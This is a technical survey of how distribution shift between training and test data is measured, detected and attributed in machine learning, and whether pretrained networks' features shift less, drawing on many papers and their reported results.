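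The term λ covers changes in the labels. If the two labels are swapped in the test data but the inputs stay the same, d is zero, but every classifier's error rates on the training and test distributions add up to 1, so λ = 1 and the bound allows any test error. Computing λ requires labels from the test distribution. For product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible, since words of praise mean much the same for books and for kitchenware.

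Reducing the distance can even increase λ. Suppose 50% of the patches from one hospital contain tumour but only 1% from another do, and an encoder makes the two hospitals' features indistinguishable. Any classifier using those features must predict tumour equally often at both hospitals, so its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least 49%. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general lower bound on λ for methods that learn such features.

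A large distance doesn't guarantee a large loss either, because the bound is only an upper limit, and often a very loose one. It holds for the true d, and estimating d from m unlabelled examples per split adds a further term,

4√((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where D measures the flexibility of H and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For linear classifiers on 1,600 features, 5,000 examples and δ = 5%, this term alone is about 9.7, and an error rate can't exceed 1. The proxy A-distance can't stand in for d in the formula, because a trained domain classifier may not be the best possible one and so gives only a lower estimate. Ben-David and colleagues say plainly that their data were too few for meaningful numbers. They did find that reviews from more distant product categories made worse training data for judging clothing reviews, so the order was informative even though the bound's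 value was not.

### What "Failing Loudly" found

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) examined how many test examples it takes to detect a shift. Their main comparison used two sets of small images, MNIST, which has handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They altered only the test images. Some alterations added noise, some rotated, shifted and enlarged the images, some were adversarial, and some removed images of one class. Most came in several strengths, and they affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the data. The researchers then tested for a difference using between 10 and 10,000 test images, at a 5% significance threshold, on five random splits.

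Rabanser and colleagues paired each test with several ways of shrinking the images to fewer numbers. These included standard statistical compression, an untrained neural encoder, and the class probabilities output by a classifier trained on the task. Here is the share of shifts that some of the combinations detected:

| Test and input | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
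| KS tests on class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on untrained encoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the class probabilities did best overall, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues because the Bonferroni correction is so cautious. The domain classifier did poorly with 100 images or fewer because it uses half of them for training. MMD was run on at most 1,000 images because it needs so much computation.

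Detection depended at least as much on the type of shift as on the test. With 10,000 images, the best method detected every strong shift but only 10% of faint noise cases. Removing images of a single class was also hard to detect. The method caught it 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

Class probabilities take little compute and are sensitive to shift, but they come from the classifier being monitored. They are suitable for detecting shift when only one classifier is in use. When a pretrained network is compared with one trained from scratch, each would produce its own probabilities, and so its own distance between the same two splits. A fixed encoder that isn't one of the networks being compared gives a single distance for both.

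### Significance, size and harm

A p-value measures how sure one can be that two distributions differ, and with enough data one can be sure of almost any difference. With 100 examples in each split, a single KS test at the 5% threshold rejects only if Z is at least about 0.19, while with 10,000 examples about 0.02 is enough. A three-percentage-point difference in a feature's shares is therefore not significant in the first case but significant in the second, although the shift is the same. A report of a shift should give the distance and its random reference along with the p-value.

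Rabanser and colleagues found that a shift can be easy to detect yet hardly affect accuracy. Their tests detected a shift in MNIST's official split, which most people treat as random. The domain classifier's most confident examples included many sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. The p-value for the sixes was about 3 in 10 billion, but the label classifier's accuracy hardly suffered. In COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects on a turntable, training on views from one half of the circle and testing on the other half gave a clearly detectable shift and no loss of accuracy.

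One suggested way to check whether a shift is harmful is to label only the test examples that the domain classifier scores as most unusual and measure the model's performance on them. A good estimate required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the test examples. Unusual examples are not always hard, so labelling a random sample of the test data is safer when feasible.

Papers define "a large shift" differently. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives two definitions, one by the rise in a model's loss and one by a distance such as MMD. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift "harmful" only if it raises the expected loss too far, which is a useful convention. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same change in the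 data can have different causes with different effects. For example, recorded weights may rise because a hospital has started to see heavier patients, or because someone has switched the scales from kilograms to pounds.

A detector of harmful shift has to use the model. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a detector for pretrained tabular models. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict the model's original predictions on a new unlabelled batch while still getting a set of known examples right. These aims conflict less when the model is unsure about the new batch than when the batch is familiar, so the detector raises an alarm if accuracy on the known examples stays high. Across 14 datasets, it did at least as well as 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and raised far fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The paper's proof covers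 only very severe shifts, so the evidence for moderate ones is experimental.

### How far the answer depends on the encoder

A distance computed from an encoder's features reflects only the differences those features preserve. If the features don't capture colour, the measured distance between pink and purple slides would be small, even if the network under study fails on the purple ones.

The most direct test of whether the choice of encoder changes how datasets rank by distance is in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025). The paper used three versions of CLIP, which differ in size and detail, to rank various image collections by their distance from four training sets. It compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated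 and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between encoders was at least 0.83 for the Fréchet distance and for a kernel distance closely related to MMD. Rankings were unstable for another measure, which compared images with written descriptions of the training classes. The agreement on the first two measures is reassuring, but all three encoders are CLIP models, and rankings from a network trained differently might differ more.

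Milbich and colleagues tried a wider range of encoders in a weaker test. Starting from the standard split of each collection, they repeatedly swapped whole classes between the training and test sets to push the two apart. When no swap increased the distance further, they removed the classes closest to the other set. For birds they also ran the swaps in reverse, to get splits whose training and test sets were closer than in the standard one. The nine bird splits they used have Fréchet distances from 19 to 174. They then repeated the procedure with encoders that differed in architecture and pretraining, and the distances, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, grew in much the same way. But they used the same encoder to choose the swaps and to measure the resulting distances, so a rising curve was to be expected. Measuring one encoder's splits with another would have been more convincing.

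Milbich and colleagues also found that the distances between entirely different collections, such as birds and cars or cars and household products, all lay between 349 and 386. They suspect that the measure no longer reflects differences in that range.

Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, recorded neurons in the visual cortex of seven monkeys looking at photographs and predicted each neuron's activity from the features of each of eight pretrained networks. They held out certain images, such as the most colourful or those with the highest contrast, and every network predicted worse on them. When the held-out images were those with the highest values of a property such as contrast, the networks kept between 20% and 66% of their in-distribution performance. The paper reports distances between splits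 from a ResNet only, so it shows that performance drops with all eight networks but not that the distance is the same in all of them.

It seems sensible to compute the distance with two or three different kinds of encoder, and to rely on the order of the splits only where the encoders agree. Each encoder should also be tested for sensitivity to the kind of change being measured. One test is to alter some training images in that way, for example by shifting their colours. The distance between the altered and unaltered images should be clearly larger than the distance between two random halves of the training set.

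### How well distance predicts lost accuracy

On Milbich and colleagues' splits, performance fell steadily as the distance grew. The task was to find another picture of the same class, and the method with the best overall score succeeded for 79% of bird images on the closest split and 63% on the furthest. Some of that drop may have other causes, because each split tests on different species and the furthest splits contain fewer training images.

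Distance predicts performance less well when the shifts are of different kinds. Madan and colleagues compared three measures across 15 kinds of split: MMD, a domain classifier, and the average distance from each test image to its nearest training image. The nearest-image distance predicted performance best, but its Spearman correlation of −0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. This distance also stays small when the test set only changes the proportions of familiar kinds of image, because every test image still has a close neighbour in training. Cases like the indoor cats and outdoor dogs, where only a correlation changes, need other measures.

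*TabMF* (2026) reports much higher figures. It trains an encoder that turns a whole table of data into one list of numbers, and compares the distance between in-distribution and OOD tables with the average loss of accuracy on nine public tasks. The Spearman correlations between distance and accuracy loss were 0.933 and 0.917 for two versions of the encoder and 0.850 for the best older method. These estimates are rough because they come from only nine tasks. A correlation of 0.850 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97, and *TabMF* does not rank the encoders on this evidence.

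The clearest counterexample involves programs that detect AI-written text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors trained on ChatGPT's writing against text from other language models. It used the Fréchet distance and two related measures to calculate how far each model's text was from ChatGPT's. All three were negatively correlated with the loss of performance, so the detectors tended to lose less on the more distant models. This may be because a detector uses only a few of the ways in which texts differ, so a model can write very differently from ChatGPT and still share the features that the detector uses.

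A single number can also leave out a variable that affects performance. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025), a traffic-control program let fewer vehicles through as the KS distance between its training traffic and the new traffic grew. That distance measured only how the traffic was distributed. Performance also fell when the distribution stayed the same but the total number of vehicles rose or fell.

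Distances seem to work best for ordering splits that differ in the same way to different degrees, such as a series with increasingly unfamiliar bird species. They work less well for comparing different kinds of shift, such as a change of scanner and a change of patients. In either case, finding out how much accuracy a particular model loses requires testing it on labelled data.

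## How to tell new inputs from changed correlations

A distance between data splits measures the size of a shift but not its kind, and two shifts of the same size can need different remedies. If a classifier of cats and dogs fails because all its training photographs show daylight and many test photographs show night, collecting night photographs should help. If it fails because most training cats were indoors and most test cats are outdoors, more photographs from the same source would only repeat the misleading link between cats and indoor settings. Rebalancing the data so that both animals appear equally often in both settings would work better. Pretraining also tends to help more with unfamiliar inputs than with misleading correlations.

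Some measures of the distance between data splits barely increase when a correlation changes. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) used Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which colour partly predicts the label. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the training and test sets was only 0.01 when the link between colour and label was reversed in the test set, but 1.00 when the test digits were blue, a colour absent from training.

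### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues therefore describe a shift with two numbers. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, such as the setting of a photograph, with distribution p(z) in training and q(z) in the test. Let S be the set of values that occur in only one of the two datasets, and T the set of values that occur in both. Diversity shift and correlation shift are

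D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

Both measures range from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to values of z that are rare in either dataset. If z takes only a few values, the integrals become sums.

Suppose half the photographs in each dataset show cats and half show dogs. In the training data, 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. In the test data, 90% of the cats are outdoors and 90% of the dogs are indoors. Half the photographs in each dataset are indoors, so the square root is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 for each setting. Among indoor photographs, the share of cats falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the share of dogs rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the sum over labels is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The sum is also 1.6 for outdoor photographs. Correlation shift is ½ × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0.8, and diversity shift is 0 because neither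 setting is new.

If 30% of the test photographs show night and no training photograph does, diversity shift is ½ × |0 − 0.3| = 0.15. It reaches 1 only if the two datasets have no values in common.

Diversity shift differs slightly from out-of-support shift because it also counts values that occur only in training. If half the training photographs and all the test photographs show night, diversity shift is 0.25, even though the training data included night photographs. Neither diversity shift nor correlation shift measures changes in how common a shared value is. If night photographs go from 10% of the training data to 90% of the test data, and cats and dogs are equally common by day and by night, both numbers are 0, but a model that is worse at night would still lose accuracy.

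Ye and colleagues assume that there is no label shift, and they enforce this by sampling every class equally often. A fall in the share of tumour patches from 50% to 1% would therefore change neither number. Without the resampling, the fall would count as correlation shift, because a change in class frequencies also changes p(y|z).

### Estimating the two numbers

Real images don't come with a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to find them:

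1. Train the network to tell training examples from test examples. An encoder turns each image into eight features, and a classifier receives these features together with the image's label.
2. Run the encoder on both datasets and estimate the density of the features in each, for all classes together and for each class separately. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bell curve on every example and averaging the curves.
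3. Draw 10,000 points from the combined density and use them to approximate the integrals. A point counts towards diversity shift if either dataset's density is below 10⁻¹², and towards correlation shift if both are above 0.0005.

The classifier needs the label to detect changed correlations. In the cat and dog example, an indoor photograph is equally likely to come from either dataset, but an indoor photograph labelled "cat" probably comes from the training set.

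On Colored MNIST, the procedure's estimates can be checked against true values calculated with the formula. With a link as strong as the one between cats and indoor settings, and the same reversal, the true value is 0.8 and the procedure estimated 0.67. For weaker changes, with true values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, it estimated 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. The estimates are in the right order but 10% to 20% too low.

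### Where known datasets fall

These are some of the estimates from Ye and colleagues:

| Dataset | What differs between training and test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style: photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals (the Dutch tumour data) | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and digit | 0.00 | 0.55 |
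| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between setting and object | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and sculptures in place of photographs | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | A newer test set that closely resembles ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Most datasets have mainly one kind of shift. The Camelyon17 figure is above the theoretical maximum of 1 and has a standard error of 0.80, so it is nearly useless as a measurement.

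ImageNet-V2 is the surprising entry, because people can hardly see a difference between it and ImageNet. Yet models do worse on it, and Ye and colleagues suggest that changed correlations may be part of the reason. This evidence is weak because ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, and a density estimated from ten points in eight dimensions is very rough. Chance differences between such estimates could look like correlation shift. Running the procedure on random subsets of ImageNet with ten images per class would be a useful check.

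Ye and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of shift call for different training methods by comparing ordinary training with 15 methods designed for robustness. Three of them (RSC, MMD and SagNet) did better than ordinary training overall on four datasets with mostly diversity shift, and worse on three with mostly correlation shift. Two others (VREx and GroupDRO) showed the opposite pattern. Most of the gains were small. The biggest was on Colored MNIST, where another method, IRM, reached 60.2% accuracy, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training. No method beat ordinary training by much on CelebA or NICO.

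### Dividing a test set by density ratio

A natural test set usually mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so it can be more useful to sort the examples than to give the whole set one score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this with a domain classifier. For an input x, the density ratio p(x)/q(x) indicates how common such inputs are in training relative to the test. By Bayes' rule,

p(x)/q(x) = [P(training | x) / P(test | x)] × [n_test / n_training],

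where the probabilities come from the classifier and n is the number of examples from each dataset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues put test examples with a ratio below 0.2 in an out-of-support group and the rest in an in-support group.

If the two datasets are the same size, a ratio below 0.2 means the classifier gives the example more than an 83% chance of coming from the test set. With 100,000 ImageNet images and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, the same ratio corresponds to a chance above about 33%. The probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the examples given a 70% chance of coming from the test set actually come from it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues rescaled their classifier's outputs to calibrate them. They also split each test set into ten parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other nine, so that no classifier scored images it was trained on.

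The choice of threshold can reverse the result. In the cat and dog example, indoor dogs and outdoor cats each make up 5% of the training data and 45% of the test data, a ratio of 0.11. If the domain classifier recognises both animal and setting, a threshold of 0.2 puts 90% of the test photographs in the out-of-support group, even though the training data contain every combination. A threshold of 0.1 puts none in that group. With a milder correlation of 80% to 20%, the ratio is 0.25 and all the photographs are in-support at either threshold. In practice, "out-of-support" means "much rarer in training than in the test", and researchers decide how much rarer when they set the threshold.

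Cohen-Wang and colleagues placed 8,080 of the 10,000 ImageNet-V2 images and 98% of ImageNet-R in the out-of-support group. If those images had no counterpart in training, diversity shift would be at least 0.40 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.49 for ImageNet-R. Ye and colleagues estimated much lower values, 0.01 and 0.06. They use different features and a far stricter cut-off for counting an input as new, which may help explain the disagreement.

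Neither result should settle what kind of shift ImageNet-V2 is. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that its in-support and out-of-support images are hard to tell apart by eye, so the classifier may be using a subtle feature that has little to do with the task. It seems wise to report group sizes at several thresholds and to look at random examples from each group.

### TableShift's three measures

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tried to measure covariate, concept and label shift separately. TableShift has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days.

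Gardner and colleagues measured covariate shift with the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), which David Alvarez-Melis and Nicolo Fusi introduced in 2020. Optimal transport turns one dataset into another by moving its examples the shortest total distance. If the training values are 0 and 1 and the test values are 1 and 2, the average move is 1. In OTDD, the distance between two labelled examples depends on the distance between their inputs and the distance between their classes. The distance between two classes is itself an optimal transport distance between their examples. Gardner and colleagues used a faster version that treats each class as a bell-shaped distribution.

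Concept shift was measured by training a network on the training domain and computing the Fréchet distance between its features on the training and test domains. Label shift was measured as the squared difference between the two domains' shares of positive labels. If 30% of training examples and 50% of test examples are positive, the label shift is (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

Gardner and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. The true distributions are unknown, so each measure is an approximation, and none can show that a given kind of shift caused a loss of accuracy. OTDD uses the labels, so it does not isolate a change in the inputs. The Fréchet distance does not use the test labels, so swapping them all would leave this measure of "concept shift" unchanged.

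Across the 15 tasks, the measures of covariate and concept shift have a correlation of 0.99. Two intensive-care tasks probably produce most of that correlation, because their values on both measures are in the tens of billions, far above all the others. The correlation is therefore probably weak evidence that the two measures capture the same thing.

Only label shift correlated clearly with the accuracy gap, at about 0.7. But training methods designed for label shift did not close the gap, so the link may not be causal.

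Concept shift has a deeper problem when inputs are new. If no training photograph shows night, the training data do not define how likely a night photograph is to show a cat, and there is nothing to compare with the test data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid this by comparing neighbours. They use a form of optimal transport to match training inputs with nearby test inputs. The average distance between matched inputs (plus a small technical term) is the covariate shift, S_cov, and the average difference between their label distributions is the concept shift, S_cpt. They prove that

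test error ≤ training-distribution error + a·S_cov + b·S_cpt,

where a depends on how sharply the model's output and the loss can change, and b on how sharply the loss changes with the label.

Chen and Xia estimate concept shift by comparing the labels of matched examples. If 20% of the matches pair a 0 with a 1, the estimate is 0.2. Noisy labels inflate the estimate. If every label in both datasets were a coin flip, it would be about 0.5 even though nothing had changed. On a task of predicting the heat stability of enzymes, the bound followed the test error closely across 120 unseen enzyme families, and concept shift accounted for much of it. On PACS, the bound was looser but still rose and fell with the error.

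### Attributing a loss of accuracy

Measuring how much of each shift is present does not show which one lowered a model's accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) estimates this with a method called DISDE. The method compares the model's errors on inputs that occur often in both datasets, because only those inputs can show whether the relationship between inputs and labels has changed.

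DISDE defines a shared distribution s(x) proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is large only where the training and test densities, p and q, are both large. It needs no new data because it reweights existing examples. When the datasets are the same size, DISDE weights each training example by a domain classifier's probability that it came from the test set, and each test example by the probability that it came from the training set. Examples that clearly belong to one dataset therefore get little weight. This smooth weighting avoids a hard threshold, which Cai and colleagues consider arbitrary.

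Let R_p(x) be the model's average loss on input x with labels from the training distribution, and R_q(x) the same with labels from the test distribution. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

- E_s[R_p] − E_p[R_p], the loss from a greater share of familiar but difficult inputs;
- E_s[R_q − R_p], the loss from a changed relation between inputs and labels;
- E_q[R_q] − E_s[R_q], the loss from inputs that are rare or absent in training.

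Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They created each shift themselves, so they knew its cause, and then tried a remedy suited to that cause. The three middle columns show the loss in accuracy in percentage points.

| Shift | Difficult familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs | Remedy and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
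| West Virginia to Maryland, education not recorded | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education: 61% to 70% |
| People up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages: 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data: 69% to 80% |

The Maryland model and the model trained on too many young people lost similar amounts, 8.4 and 7.5 points, but needed different remedies. Marylanders are better educated on average, so people with the same recorded details had different chances of employment in the two states. Reweighting the West Virginia data by those details would not have supplied the missing variable, education. The results for age also show a weakness of the method. Its term for rare or new inputs was the largest both when the training data had no older people and when it had too few, but reweighting could help only in the second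 case.

The attribution also depends on which features are used. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to two networks that classify land use in satellite images, using each network's own features instead of the raw inputs. The network with ordinary training lost 7.4 points, all from changes in how common different features were. The other was trained with DANN, which makes the features of training and test images hard to tell apart. It lost 7.0 points, 5.3 of them from a changed relation between features and labels. DANN had reduced one kind of shift and increased another, with little effect on the total drop. This is another reason to use one fixed encoder when comparing pretrained and from-scratch networks.

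DISDE can't analyse a shift in which every test input is new, because it requires some overlap between the datasets. It also works only for losses that average over examples, so it could explain a fall in accuracy on iWildCam but not the larger fall in macro F1.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* that a small average drop in performance can hide a large one in a subgroup. Their method, SHIFT, tests whether performance has dropped by more than a chosen amount in any sufficiently large subgroup, either through covariate shift or through a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. If it has, SHIFT tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the drop. It flags any explanation that the test fails to reject, so it may flag many when the dataset is small, and a person still has to check them.

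*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a stepwise procedure for explaining a fall in a credit-risk model's performance. The procedure tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains the fall, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes whatever remains to a changed relation between borrowers' details and repayment. The remainder may also include covariate shift that the earlier steps missed. *TRACE* (2026) instead bounds how much performance on the original data changes when a new model replaces an old one. The bound has separate terms for covariate shift, the difference between the models, and each model's gap between training and test performance.

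Even a correct attribution may not identify what happened in the world, as the hospital scales example showed. Leest and colleagues therefore call for methods that separate changes in the population from changes in how its data are processed and recorded.

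## Do pretrained networks' internal representations shift less?

Pretrained networks may "shift less" in the sense that their features differ less between the splits. Testing this requires comparing the splits using each network's own features rather than features from one fixed encoder.

There is little direct evidence on this question. Only three published studies seem to make a relevant comparison between pretrained and from-scratch networks of the same architecture, and none measures the distances between training, validation and test splits. One found the features of from-scratch networks more stable, one was inconclusive, and one indirectly supports the claim that pretrained networks' representations shift less. Far more studies examine how feature shift relates to accuracy, but they don't compare pretrained networks with others.

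### The representation shift metric

Stacke and colleagues designed their representation shift metric for tumour classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Run the training images and the new images through the trained network as far as its last convolutional layer. This layer has many filters. Each responds to some visual pattern and produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly the pattern appears in each part of the image.
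2. Average each grid, so that every image has one number per filter.
3. For each filter, compute the optimal transport distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, between its numbers on the two sets of images.
4. Average the distances over all the filters.

With L filters, and with pᵢ and qᵢ as the distributions of filter i's numbers on the two sets, the representation shift is

R = (1/L) Σᵢ W(pᵢ, qᵢ).

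Suppose a filter outputs 1 and 3 on two training images, and 2 and 6 on two new images. Turning the first pair into the second with the least total movement means moving 1 to 2 and 3 to 6, so W = (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If the layer's only other filter outputs the same values on both sets, its W is 0, and R = (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

The metric needs no labels, so a hospital could compute it for a new scanner before anyone annotates a slide. It gives a warning about a whole dataset and does not test individual images.

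In their scanner experiments, Stacke and colleagues tested random colour changes and two treatments that made the colours of all the images more alike. Without treatment, the networks had large representation shifts and lost an average of 21.7 points of accuracy on two unfamiliar scanners. Random colour changes reduced the average loss to 4.75 points, and all three treatments greatly reduced representation shift.

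The negative correlation between R and accuracy was imperfect, partly because the layers after the last convolutional one can suppress a change in the features or amplify it. The metric also doesn't detect changes in how filters vary together, a limitation it shares with KS tests on single features. A later version measures the shift at every layer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that this version's correlation with performance was strongly negative but depended on the layer, the network, the dataset and the distance measure.

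### Feature shift across layers and classes

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) measured feature shift throughout a ResNet-50, a standard image network. They used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

ResNet-50's batch normalisation layers subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a standard deviation, both normally calculated from the training data. Features of blurred images have different means and standard deviations, so later layers receive features that are off-centre or on the wrong scale. Schneider and colleagues calculated a Wasserstein distance between the statistics of clean and corrupted images at each layer, and found the largest shift in early and late layers that shrink the image grid.

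This distance, averaged over layers, correlated with the network's error. A straight line fitted to one kind of corruption predicted accuracy on that kind to within about 1 to 2 points, but its predictions were off by about 5 to 15 points for other kinds in the same category, such as different types of noise.

This correlation alone doesn't show that feature shift causes errors, because heavy blur both moves the features and destroys detail. Schneider and colleagues therefore recalculated the means and standard deviations on unlabelled corrupted images without changing the network's weights. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, compared with about 76% on clean images. So part of the loss came from shifted features, and the corrupted images still contained information the network could use.

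The correction did not help on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs on which ResNet-50's error stayed above 99%. Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, distinguish shifts that such corrections can fix from those they can't. They call a change, such as a new scanner, "measurement shift" if restoring the old features is enough to restore performance. Their method stores a histogram of each feature on the training data, then adjusts the encoder on unlabelled new data until the histograms match.

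Matching histograms can't help if the features a network learned before the shift no longer identify the class. For example, the "person" class in one collection of computer-generated images contains only two figures, shown from different angles and in different light. A network can learn to recognise them by details that real people don't share.

Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, measured how far each class moves. They used a ResNet-34 pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels, and a corrupted version of the same dataset with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. If μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c on clean images and μ′_c is its mean on corrupted images, the average shift over C classes is

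Δ = (1/C) Σ_c ‖μ_c − μ′_c‖.

To classify an image with features f(x), they calculated f(x)·μ_c for each class and chose the class with the highest score. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as Δ grew. They found a similar pattern for a second encoder, where they treated the pretraining data as unknown and used groups of similar images in place of classes.

This classifier's scores depend on the class means. If no feature vector is longer than R and no class mean moves further than ε, replacing the old means with the new ones changes the difference between two classes' scores by at most 2Rε, and possibly by less. The experiment had no from-scratch network for comparison, so it shows that pretrained features can move and that accuracy falls when they do, but not whether they move less than features learned from scratch.

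Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues (2021), in *Shift-Robust GNNs*, found a similar relationship in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On three datasets, they drew 100 biased training samples and measured how far each sample's features were from those of the whole graph. Performance was lower when the distance was larger.

### The three direct comparisons

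Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, 2022) tested how much features change when an image rotates. They rotated each image in steps of 45 degrees and measured the average distance of the eight copies' features from their mean. They then divided this by the average distance between the features of different images.

Kvinge and colleagues trained networks to recognise nine kinds of vessel in overhead images. For each of four architectures, they trained five networks from random weights and five from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The from-scratch networks' features changed less under rotation, although the pretrained networks tended to be slightly more accurate. The result was less clear for the networks' final class probabilities.

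One possible reason is that most objects in ImageNet appear the right way up, so pretraining does little to make a network insensitive to rotation. The result is evidence against a general claim that pretraining makes features more stable, but it is weak evidence about distribution shift. Ships seen from above can point in any direction, so a rotated image is hardly out-of-distribution.

In *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation*, Mathis, Biasi and colleagues (2019) used a more realistic shift. Their networks located 22 body parts, such as knees and hooves, in videos of horses. The researchers trained the networks on ten horses at a time and tested them on new frames of the same horses and on the other 20. Pretraining clearly improved accuracy on the unfamiliar horses, and the researchers suspected that more stable features might explain why some networks generalized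 better than others.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images. It equals 1 if one set is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. By this measure, the early layers of pretrained and from-scratch networks were similar for both familiar and unfamiliar horses, while the later layers differed. The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar horses was inconclusive. CKA may also be the wrong tool for this question, since it compares two networks on the same images and doesn't measure how far the features of one group of horses lie from those of the other.

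The indirect support comes from Schneider and colleagues, who applied their batch normalisation correction to two versions of ResNeXt-101, a larger image network. One was trained only on ImageNet, while the other was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The table gives their errors on ImageNet-C relative to those of AlexNet, an older network whose error counts as 100. Lower is better.

| Network | Training data | Error before correction | Error after correction |
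|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Wider ResNeXt-101 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 45.7 | 47.3 |

The correction reduced the ImageNet-only network's error by 9.9 points but made almost no difference to the pretrained network of the same size. Schneider and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining can remove the shift in feature means and variances. This is reasonable, but the table shows only the effect of correcting the statistics, not how far they moved. The ImageNet-A result shows that a correction can fail even when a network performs badly because of a shift. Measuring the feature distances in both networks directly would provide stronger evidence.

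### Pretrained features can reveal a shift

Pretraining may even increase the measured distance between two datasets, because it can teach a network to represent differences that the task doesn't require. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, give an example with Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled as positive or negative. Its training set has 1.6 million tweets, labelled using emoticons such as ":)" and ":(", which the creators then removed from the text. The 359 test tweets mention chosen subjects, and people labelled them by hand.

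Vargas and colleagues ran both sets through six pretrained language models and reduced the features to the two directions in which they varied most. The two sets were visibly separate in five of the models, more clearly in GPT-2, Falcon 7B and Llama-2 7B than in the other two, where they overlapped somewhat. Larger models tended to separate the sets more, although the models also differ in training data and design.

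A fixed model produces the same features for the same input, so if the feature distributions really differ, the tweets must differ too. Vargas and colleagues describe their method as qualitative. They also did not plot the features of a network trained from scratch, so the separation doesn't show whether pretraining increased or reduced the distance between the distributions.

The pretrained features were still useful for classifying the test tweets despite the separation. A linear probe trained on GPT-2's features of 300 test tweets reached 86.3% accuracy on the other 59. The same kind of probe on a GPT-2 with random weights reached 57.8%. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on 20,000 training tweets gave 84.1% on the full test set, but this is not directly comparable with the 86.3%, because the probe was trained on data from the test distribution.

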